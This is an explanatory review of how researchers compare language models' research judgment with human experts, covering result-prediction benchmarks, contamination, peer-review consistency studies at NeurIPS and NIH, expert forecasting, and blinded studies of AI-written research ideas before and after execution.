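# Measuring AI research judgment against expert judgment in science and alignment

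## What is research judgment, and how can a model's be compared with an expert's?

Research judgment is the ability to decide what is worth studying, predict what a study will show and work out what its results mean. Many papers call it research taste. The other part of research is execution, which means writing the code, running the experiments and producing the numbers for a study that someone has already specified. Since 2024, several research groups have given human experts and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) the same judgment problems and compared their scores.

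Suppose a researcher changes the data she uses to train a small language model, and its score on a maths test goes up by two points. She has computer time for one more experiment. She could train a much larger model on the new data to see whether the gain grows, or train the same small model five more times from different random starting points to see whether the gain was luck. Both experiments are routine, but to choose between them she needs to know roughly how much such scores vary between runs and what she would do with each result. The large run would be wasted if the gain was luck, and she would learn little from the repeats if she already knew that such scores barely vary.

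Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction in AI development, separating engineering from deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Anthropic reports that its model Claude already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them at choosing goals.

Papers on research taste don't all measure the same part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results as taste, but measures only the last two, on problems given to the model. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of what to read as part of taste. A high score in one of these senses is weak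 evidence about the others, since a person can be very good at getting results from a given problem but very bad at finding one.

The comparison matters because much of the work that people in AI research have not handed to AI is judgment. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Evidence that models judge as well as experts would strengthen the case for handing over such decisions, whether one kind at a time or nearly all of them, so a flawed comparison could lead people to hand them over without good reason.

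### The tasks

Researchers have tested models on four kinds of task, one of which is predicting results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, wrote a second version of each with different results, and asked neuroscientists and models to pick the original. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two competing AI methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which would perform better.

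Models also referee finished papers, judging whether they are sound or good enough to publish. They rank proposals and research directions that nobody has pursued yet. They also choose the next experiment in a project under way, as in an Anthropic test that starts from points in real research sessions just before the researcher took a detour.

Choosing experiments is the hardest of these to test on its own, because a model that codes badly will look like one that chooses badly. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore have both human and AI participants describe their experiments only in words. A separate model, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Kanke also has a separate model carry out every proposed experiment.

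### What counts as a right answer

Scoring research judgment requires a reference answer. Researchers have used three kinds: measured results, expert opinion, and the research community's later response.

Measured results are the firmest basis for judging research ideas. Wen and colleagues count the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on which each method did better and call the method with more wins the better idea, dropping ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. But if one method beats another on four benchmarks out of five, that doesn't show whether either was worth a year of anyone's time. Kanke can run an experiment to check whether its result matches the forecast, but raters have to judge the experiment's research value. Kanke uses three language models, which score it from 0 to 3.

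Even the measured part depends on how someone framed the question. Four of Kanke's AI agents proposed versions of an experiment testing whether a model's own mistakes do more damage than random mistakes of the same size. The reviewers, also language models, concluded from all four results that they do. Three of the agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, which their experiments exceeded, but the fourth had set it at 8, so its experiment was recorded as a miss. Results are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each, with a new random start each time, and estimated the lowest error any forecaster could achieve, which is about a third of the error from predicting the previous score again.

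Some research has no measurable outcome, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of AI safety work that involves forecasting risks from future systems. The paper uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers as its reference answer. Because these researchers often disagree, it keeps only pairs of proposals where they felt sure of their preference and scored the two well apart. This makes the test cleaner but excludes the close calls.

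Experts can also agree on something false. Wen and colleagues had five specialists vote on each of 45 pairs of ideas. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. The 75.1% also overstates how much the specialists agreed, because each vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. If expert opinion had been the reference answer, a model that shared the specialists' mistakes would have scored well.

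The remaining option is to use the field's response as the reference, such as whether a conference accepted the paper, how often others cited it, and whether anyone took up the direction. This covers thousands of papers without anyone having to hire a panel, but it also reflects fame and fashion. A middling paper from a well-known laboratory finds readers that a better one from an unknown group does not, and papers on topics that are popular that year collect more citations.

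Zhong and colleagues compare models' proposals with the later work of whole fields. They have models write proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then measure how closely the proposals match what the same communities published in 2026. They concede that a proposal with no match may be a good direction that the field has yet to take, and they ran a blinded expert review to check. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, report how often a model picks the direction that a paper's authors wrote down (45.0% to 67.5% across eight models). They present this rate as a description of the model's preferences and don't treat citation measures or the authors' own choices as the correct answer.

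### Reading the scores

Many of these tests use pairwise comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two ideas, papers or proposals. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct picks, and random guessing scores 50% on average. On a small test, it is hard to distinguish a judge with 60% accuracy from one who is guessing. For example, on the 92 pairs in the test that Baig and colleagues built, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts.

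Many models change their answer when the two options swap places. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore presents every question in both orders and counts it as correct only if the model is right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, one that always picks the first option scores zero, and one that consistently follows some irrelevant feature, such as length, still scores about 50%. So a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows nothing. Wen and colleagues apply the same rule to their models, but their human experts gave a single answer per pair, which puts the models at a slight disadvantage.

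An AI judge can also agree with experts on most pairs of proposals but be worse at identifying their favourite, which matters more to someone who can fund only one project. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), one AI judge put pairs of proposals in the same order as a human panel 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for human reviewers. It picked the panel's favourite proposal 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the human reviewers.

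Where the prediction is a number, researchers often report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when large predictions go with large results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85. Squaring r gives R squared, the share of the variation in the results that a straight line through the predictions accounts for, which here is 72%.

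Neither figure is sensitive to scale. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, r is a perfect 1 even though every forecast is double the true effect. Some authors compute R squared from the raw forecasts, without fitting a line first. The same predictions then score −6, while predicting the average every time would score 0, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

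Correlation also works on rankings. Luo and colleagues compared which test items different judges found hard. The correlation averaged 0.15 between a model and the human experts, but 0.75 between two models. The models tended to struggle with the same items, so a second model is probably a poor check on the first.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right; if only 60 are, the forecaster is overconfident. Luo and colleagues use the word more loosely, calling a judge calibrated when its more confident answers are more often right. A model that is right 55% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, and 70% of the time when it is 99%, would count as calibrated by that definition. Its stated confidence would help rank its answers from better to worse, but shouldn't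 be read as the probability that an answer is right.

### Contamination

A model may score well because the answer, or traces of it, appeared in its training data, or because the model found it by searching during the test. This is called contamination. The risk is obvious for published experiments, since language models are trained on enormous collections of text that include scientific papers.

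The common remedy is to test models on events from after their training data end. *SciPredict* (2026), a set of questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, uses only papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. Wen and colleagues require at least one idea in each test pair to date from after 1 June 2024, when their main model's training data end, and they bar their search tool from anything later. A cutoff date protects a test only against models whose training data end before it, so newer models may have seen the answers. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep moving their date forward as new papers come out. Only two of their six models had finished training before 2026, and those two matched more of the human ideas than the later models did, which suggests that exposure to the answers did little to raise the scores.

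Unpublished results give stronger protection against leakage. Wen and colleagues trained a general model further on past pairs of ideas, then also tested it on 35 ideas whose results had never been public. It scored 63.6%, against 77% on the published pairs. With so few ideas, it is hard to tell whether leakage, a different kind of idea or luck explains the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn also guard against leakage by writing their tasks from scratch and keeping them private. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) traces the principle to blind challenges that predate language models, such as CASP, in which the organisers hold back measured protein structures until the teams have submitted their predictions.

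Looking for signs of memorisation after the fact is less convincing. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that the model predicts well even though they are hard to compress, which is a sign of memorisation. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in their test items. But for models with known training data, scores on this check overlapped heavily between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. The check catches a famous speech that appears many times in the training data, but could easily miss a paper that appears once. Their other check is more convincing. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers had had more time to leak into the training data.

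### Before and after the outcome

A test of research judgment is retrospective if the work is finished and only the judge doesn't know the outcome, and prospective if the judge commits to an answer before anyone knows the outcome. Luo and colleagues call their test forward-looking because it requires prediction, while most science tests for models require recall. But their test is retrospective, since every study in it had already been published.

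The difference matters even without leakage. Failed experiments seldom reach a journal, so a judge who does well on published work may do worse on the mix of successes and failures in a working laboratory. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the results. Wen and colleagues noticed that papers tend to describe the rival method briefly and perhaps unfairly, so they used the rival's own paper for a fuller account. Finished projects also don't show what the rejected options would have found.

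*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) says that a proper prospective version of its test would require time-stamped copies of the model, the prompts and the forecasts, all fixed before the target papers are collected, and a scoring rule announced in advance. It states clearly that it did not run such a test.

Kanke comes closer. Each AI agent reads a recent paper, proposes five small experiments, assigns a probability to each outcome and ranks the five. Another model then attempts all five, regardless of rank. Jaffe and Sherburn also use live experiments, and they knew of no earlier test that was prospective, used real outcomes and kept execution out of the score. These designs are expensive and suit questions that can be answered quickly. Kanke allows each experiment 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours of processor time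 per attempt, and an attempt by one of their human experts cost $9,123 on average. Neither design could test a decision such as whether to start a new research programme, whose outcome may not be known for years.

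## How consistent and how accurate are the experts themselves?

When a model matches experts on a test of research judgment, the scores alone don't show whether the model judges well or the experts judge badly. Most of what researchers know about expert judgment comes from peer review of conference papers and grant applications. Consistency is easier to study than accuracy because it takes only two verdicts on the same piece of work, and nobody has to know which is right.

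### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the two programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Their paper on the experiment, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), reports that 166 submissions went through both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

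That number is hard to interpret without the disagreement rate for committees that choose at random. If each committee accepted 22.5% of papers by lottery, which is close to the acceptance rate in the rest of the conference, the first would accept a paper that the second rejects 0.225 × 0.775 = 17.4% of the time. The reverse would happen equally often, so they would disagree on about 35% of papers. The real committees each accepted about 26%, and lotteries at that rate would disagree on about 39%. So the review process produced about a third less disagreement than a lottery at the same acceptance rate.

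Many researchers were more struck that, in the same experiment, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This figure is rough because each committee accepted only 40-odd papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% for random choice, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The disagreement rate is slightly lower than in 2014 because the 882 include 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews, all of which count as agreements. Without them the rate is 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. *The Review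 Lottery* (2026) estimates review noise at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and its simulated committees for 2021 disagree about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS.

Agreement was lowest on the papers that the committees liked most. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. This complicates any test that asks a model to find a panel's favourite proposal, because a second panel might well have had a different favourite.

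Cortes and Lawrence also tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. They treat the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as a sum of three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After the organisers corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

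Personal opinion may account for more than half of the variance in scores. With these variances, the scores of two single reviewers should correlate at about 0.50, and Cortes and Lawrence point out that the two committees' scores correlated at 0.55. But each committee's score was an average over several reviewers, which should have cancelled out much of the personal opinion. With three reviewers on each committee, the same variances imply a correlation of about 0.75. Their simulation also predicts more agreement than was observed. In the simulation, a second committee accepts about 63% of the papers the first accepted, while the actual figure was about 50%, although that gap is within the margin of error.

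### Grant reviewers

Reviewers can also disagree in fields more settled than machine learning, which has grown very quickly and has many student reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers of the same application in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

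*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how many points they took off for a given number of weaknesses, so two reviewers could find the same three faults and give quite different scores.

The choice of applications made the reviewers' task unusually hard. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and the others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate excellent applications from good ones, and the study could not test whether they could reliably spot hopeless ones.

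Other studies have found more agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites studies in which the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the proposals themselves, ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and from 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European research scheme, found high agreement both between independent reviewers and between their scores and the final consensus. It suggests that strong proposals and stiff competition for the grants may partly explain this.

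If some kinds of reviewer were much more consistent than others, a test could recruit them. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement varied with factors such as experience, expertise, research area, how similar the reviewers were and how deeply they reviewed. Several of these factors had a statistically detectable association with agreement, but most of the effects were small. Recruiting more senior reviewers is therefore unlikely to fix an unreliable expert baseline.

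### Review scores and later success

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, which would agree almost perfectly but choose badly. So they also compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate.

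For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite.

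Cortes and Lawrence then traced 680 of the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. Among these, review scores and citations correlated at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

A correlation of 0.22 only weakly supports the first half of that conclusion, and the second half needs a qualification. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. Reviewers who can tell a 4 from an 8 may therefore produce scores that barely correlate with citations when every paper is a 7 or an 8. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, and the main score was supposed to reward rigour as well as likely influence.

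NIH scores have the same problem at the top of the range. An earlier analysis of NIH grants found that better scores went with more citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data for 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20 percentiles, and found that the scores separated productive grants from unproductive ones poorly. Nobody can fully compare funded projects with rejected ones, because the projects that NIH turned down mostly have no results to count. But funders make their hardest choices at the top of the range, so poor discrimination there is a practical failure even if reviewers are good at rejecting weak applications.

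### Forecasting experiments

Experimental results are a cleaner check on experts than citations. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of a large online experiment on motivation. Participants earned points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes, and each group had a different incentive, such as a higher piece rate, a payment to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The experts saw the results for three groups and predicted the average score in 15 others.

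The average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Some experts guessed too high and others too low, so much of their error cancelled out. Experts with higher rank, more citations or more experience in the relevant field weren't more accurate. A model may be more accurate than the typical expert but less accurate than the average of a group, so a test's result depends on which of the two it uses as the baseline.

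DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from students and online workers. Experts came closer than these groups to the actual scores, but were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. A model that equalled these experts on a test that measures only correlation or ranking would therefore not have shown any expertise.

Forecasting whether a published finding will hold up is closer to what a referee does. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) covered 44 psychology findings that other teams were trying to replicate. Researchers first gave their own estimates in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. When the paper was published, 41 replications had finished and 16 of them had succeeded. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting success, the market correctly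 predicted 71% of the outcomes and the survey 58%.

Predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time, so the survey looks weak and the market only moderately good. But no forecaster could have known in advance that most of the replications would fail, and the researchers were too optimistic about their field as a whole. The gap between market and survey is also uncertain because there were only 41 findings. Still, the result suggests that researchers collectively know more than a simple poll shows, at least when they can bet on what they know and see how others bet.

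### Model-written ideas, before and after execution

These studies all concern work by people. Two linked Stanford studies used expert ratings to compare ideas written by people with those written by a language model, then checked the ratings by having researchers carry out the ideas.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, which all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Another model then rewrote every idea in a common format and style. This seems to have hidden which ideas were human and which were AI, since experts who tried to tell them apart in a small check were right 50% of the time. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

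The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference held whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement, 5.19 against 4.55, but that difference was less robust. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. A third group, made up of the AI ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand as the best, scored 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall.

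The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 candidates on each topic. Only about 200 of those were distinct, but that still gave it many to choose from.

The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. It did 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% of the time for ICLR 2024 papers about language models. An average over more than a hundred reviews can reveal a difference between two groups of ideas even if a single rating provides almost no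 information about a single idea.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was then randomly assigned an idea, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. They completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours before writing a short paper. Then 58 new reviewers, also blind to the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

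| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas dropped by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas barely changed except on the overall score. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but with only 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not rule out that this lead was due to chance. The results therefore show that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

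Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers gave the code for both kinds of project the same average score and judged both about equally faithful to the original ideas. To save money, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the human evaluation planned in six of the AI ideas, and at least one reviewer marked a project down for this. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

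The reviewers' comments give a better explanation. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough" and admitted that this was hard to predict. Once there were results, reviewers wrote about weak gains, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposal. AI-written plans could also look more complete than they were, and one proposed an experiment on a dataset that didn't exist.

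Some of the drop may be regression to the mean. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. When ratings are this noisy, a group with unusually high scores tends to score lower when new reviewers rate it. This could account for perhaps half a point of the AI ideas' 1.9-point drop in effectiveness.

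There is no clear evidence that the early ratings predicted how individual ideas would score after execution. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, and excitement scores for the AI ideas correlated at −0.32. With 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, and because both sets of scores are noisy, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The two studies are therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated one group of proposals, but weaker evidence that ratings of proposals are worthless.

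The finding about reviewers is consistent with the study by Wen and colleagues, where the specialists' votes were at chance level. It should hold up longer than the finding about AI ideas, which came from a 2024 model and one narrow kind of research. Reviewers don't always favour AI ideas. In the blinded review that Zhong and colleagues ran with newer models, experts rated AI proposals below work published in 2026, and the gap was widest on expected success. But the human ideas in that review had already lasted long enough to become papers, while those in the Stanford studies were mostly a few days old.

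### What can be said for the experts

Much of the disagreement between committees concerns papers that could reasonably go either way. At NeurIPS 2021, senior reviewers marked whether a decision could move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, such as a borderline acceptance and a rejection, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also surveyed senior reviewers of the papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real dispute.

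This only partly supports the experts. Counting near misses as agreement would make random decisions look more consistent too, so the 16.0% shouldn't be compared with the old chance rate of 35.1%. Reviewers stood by the original decision in another 45% of the answers and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. The two committees also reached unanimous but opposite verdicts on 24 papers.

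Experts agree more often about weak work than strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best. Part of this gap is due to chance, since two strict reviewers would agree on most rejections even if their judgments were unrelated. Still, an expert baseline is probably more trustworthy on a test that mixes good and bad proposals than on one that compares only strong ones.

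Groups can do better than individuals, as the forecasts that DellaVigna and Pope collected show. But getting a precise average takes many people. An NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per application, while Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated that the precision NIH wanted would require substantially more. Cortes and Lawrence found that extra reviewers make decisions on conference papers more consistent, but that each one improves consistency less than the one before.

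How a group reaches its answer also matters. DellaVigna and Pope averaged forecasts that people had made separately, whereas members of grant panels discuss the applications. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications. Panel members had persuaded one another, and each panel had settled on a different answer. A test that takes its reference answers from one panel's consensus can therefore look very reliable even though another panel might have given different answers.

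Disagreement between reviewers can also be useful. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, notes that no reviewer knows a whole field and that funders want reviewers with different expertise. One reviewer may notice a flaw in the statistics, and another may notice that the experiment has been done before. Cortes and Lawrence add that it is better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same one, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time. Using a single model as the judge everywhere would carry that risk.

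Finally, reviewing ideas is different from deciding what to try next in one's own project. Reviewers in the first Stanford study spent about half an hour on each idea. A researcher working on her own project may have spent months with the data, can run a small test before committing, and finds out fairly soon whether she was right. None of the experiments on reviewers measured this kind of judgment, so they can't show that researchers are bad at it.

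The little evidence on how researchers see their own work is not very reassuring. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise a survey in which the NeurIPS 2021 organisers asked authors about their submissions. The median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. That may only show that authors misjudge committees, whose decisions the duplicate reviews suggest are hard to predict. But co-authors who were asked to rank their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

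## Can models predict the results of scientific experiments better than experts?

Language models have clearly beaten human experts at predicting results in one field, neuroscience, on a test that only requires picking the real result from two candidates. In social science, GPT-4 has done about as well as groups of human forecasters. On harder questions from physics, biology and chemistry, models and experts both get about four out of five wrong. All of these tests score predictions against measured results, but they differ a lot in how much the question reveals about the answer.

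### Picking the real neuroscience result

Luo and colleagues call their test of real and altered abstracts BrainBench. The abstracts date from 2023, and each altered version keeps the original background and methods but changes the findings, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The altered version had to be false but coherent, so any later sentence that revealed the original finding had to change too. Neuroscientists created 200 items this way and GPT-4 created another 100, and the test results were similar on both sets.

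Luo and colleagues trusted the human experts not to look anything up, and dropped any answer where the expert recognised the study. The 171 experts averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or university staff.

The models didn't answer a question at all. Luo and colleagues ran each version through the model separately and measured its perplexity, which is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of t tokens,

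perplexity = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ]

If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Suppose the original abstract reports that blocking a receptor "impaired" memory, and the altered version changes "impaired" to "improved". After the background and methods, the model might give "impaired" a probability of 0.6 and "improved" a probability of 0.2. If all the other words are equally likely in both versions, the original has the lower perplexity, so the model gets the item right.

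The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, and every model beat the experts' average. Guessing scores 50%, so these figures understate the gap. If a judge can answer a share k of the items and guesses the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which puts k at about 63% for the models and about 27% for the experts. The experts' score rose to only 66.2% when counting just the fifth of their answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item.

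These scores are for experts working alone. Each of the 200 items received about five human answers. If five experts voted on every item and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 74% of the time. Experts tend to get the same items wrong, so a panel's actual accuracy would probably be lower. A panel would therefore probably still have scored below the models, but by less than individual experts did.

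### Knowledge of the brain or of neuroscience papers?

The models in this test were early open ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral, and versions with 7 billion parameters did about as well as versions ten times larger. BrainBench therefore probably doesn't require much reasoning. The models may also have simply detected the editing. Each altered abstract contains phrases inserted by someone other than its original authors, and these may fit slightly less well. A worse fit would raise perplexity even if it had nothing to do with neuroscience.

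Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that contained the changed results. Accuracy fell sharply, so clumsy wording in those sentences can't explain most of the score. They also mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Accuracy fell again, so the models were using information about the particular study, not just general neuroscience context.

Neither check shows which information the models used. Researchers write the background of an abstract after they know the results, and they usually pose the question in a way that leads up to the answer. For example, an abstract that opens by saying that little is known about how a brain region suppresses fear is unlikely to report that the region increases fear. A model that relied on such hints would do worse without the background, but so would a model that worked out the result from the methods. Removing the background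 but keeping the methods would help distinguish the two. The experts saw the same hints, though, so the models were at least better at using them.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Besides the checks on the existing models, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test's own abstracts, so it can't have memorised the answers. Luo and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman, although the title of the paper about that model claims only that it matches domain experts. But if a small model trained only on neuroscience papers can do this well, much of BrainBench must be solvable from patterns in neuroscience writing.

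Luo and colleagues don't regard this reliance on patterns as a flaw. They suspect that predicting results in neuroscience depends on many noisy signals scattered across the literature, and that step-by-step reasoning would add little. An expert's intuition also comes from patterns, drawn from far fewer papers. This defence is fair if the patterns concern which results usually follow from which methods, but poor if they concern how authors introduce a finding they already have.

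The researchers also trained one of the 7-billion-parameter models further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, or six more items out of 200. Their significance test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after the training, not the number of right answers. Training on neuroscience papers should make any neuroscience abstract more predictable, so the test is weak evidence that the model became better at choosing the correct abstract.

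### Simulating the participants

Social scientists can test a model's predictions without showing it an abstract. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as the participants and calculated its predicted effects from those answers.

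*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes the usual prompt for simulating a participant, which contains the participant's demographic details, the question and the answer options. For example, an experiment might test whether an article about flood damage raises support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 would answer once as a 34-year-old Texan who has read the article, once as a 61-year-old from Ohio who hasn't, and so on through a representative sample. Researchers then calculate the predicted effect from these answers rather than asking the model what the experiment will show. If the simulated readers average 4.6 and the others 4.2, the predicted effect is 0.4.

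The correlation of 0.85 across the 70 experiments comes from the team's working paper. It was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't be the main explanation for the correlation. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed a plan before collecting data, so the archive should contain fewer results found by trying many analyses and reporting the best one.

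The working paper described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. A revised version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as first author, covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. It makes the more modest claim that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the actual effects, but they were systematically too large.

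Forecasts that exaggerate effect sizes can still help a researcher choose which of several messages to test. They are much less useful for deciding how many people to recruit, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who plans for an effect twice the true size will recruit about a quarter of the participants she needs.

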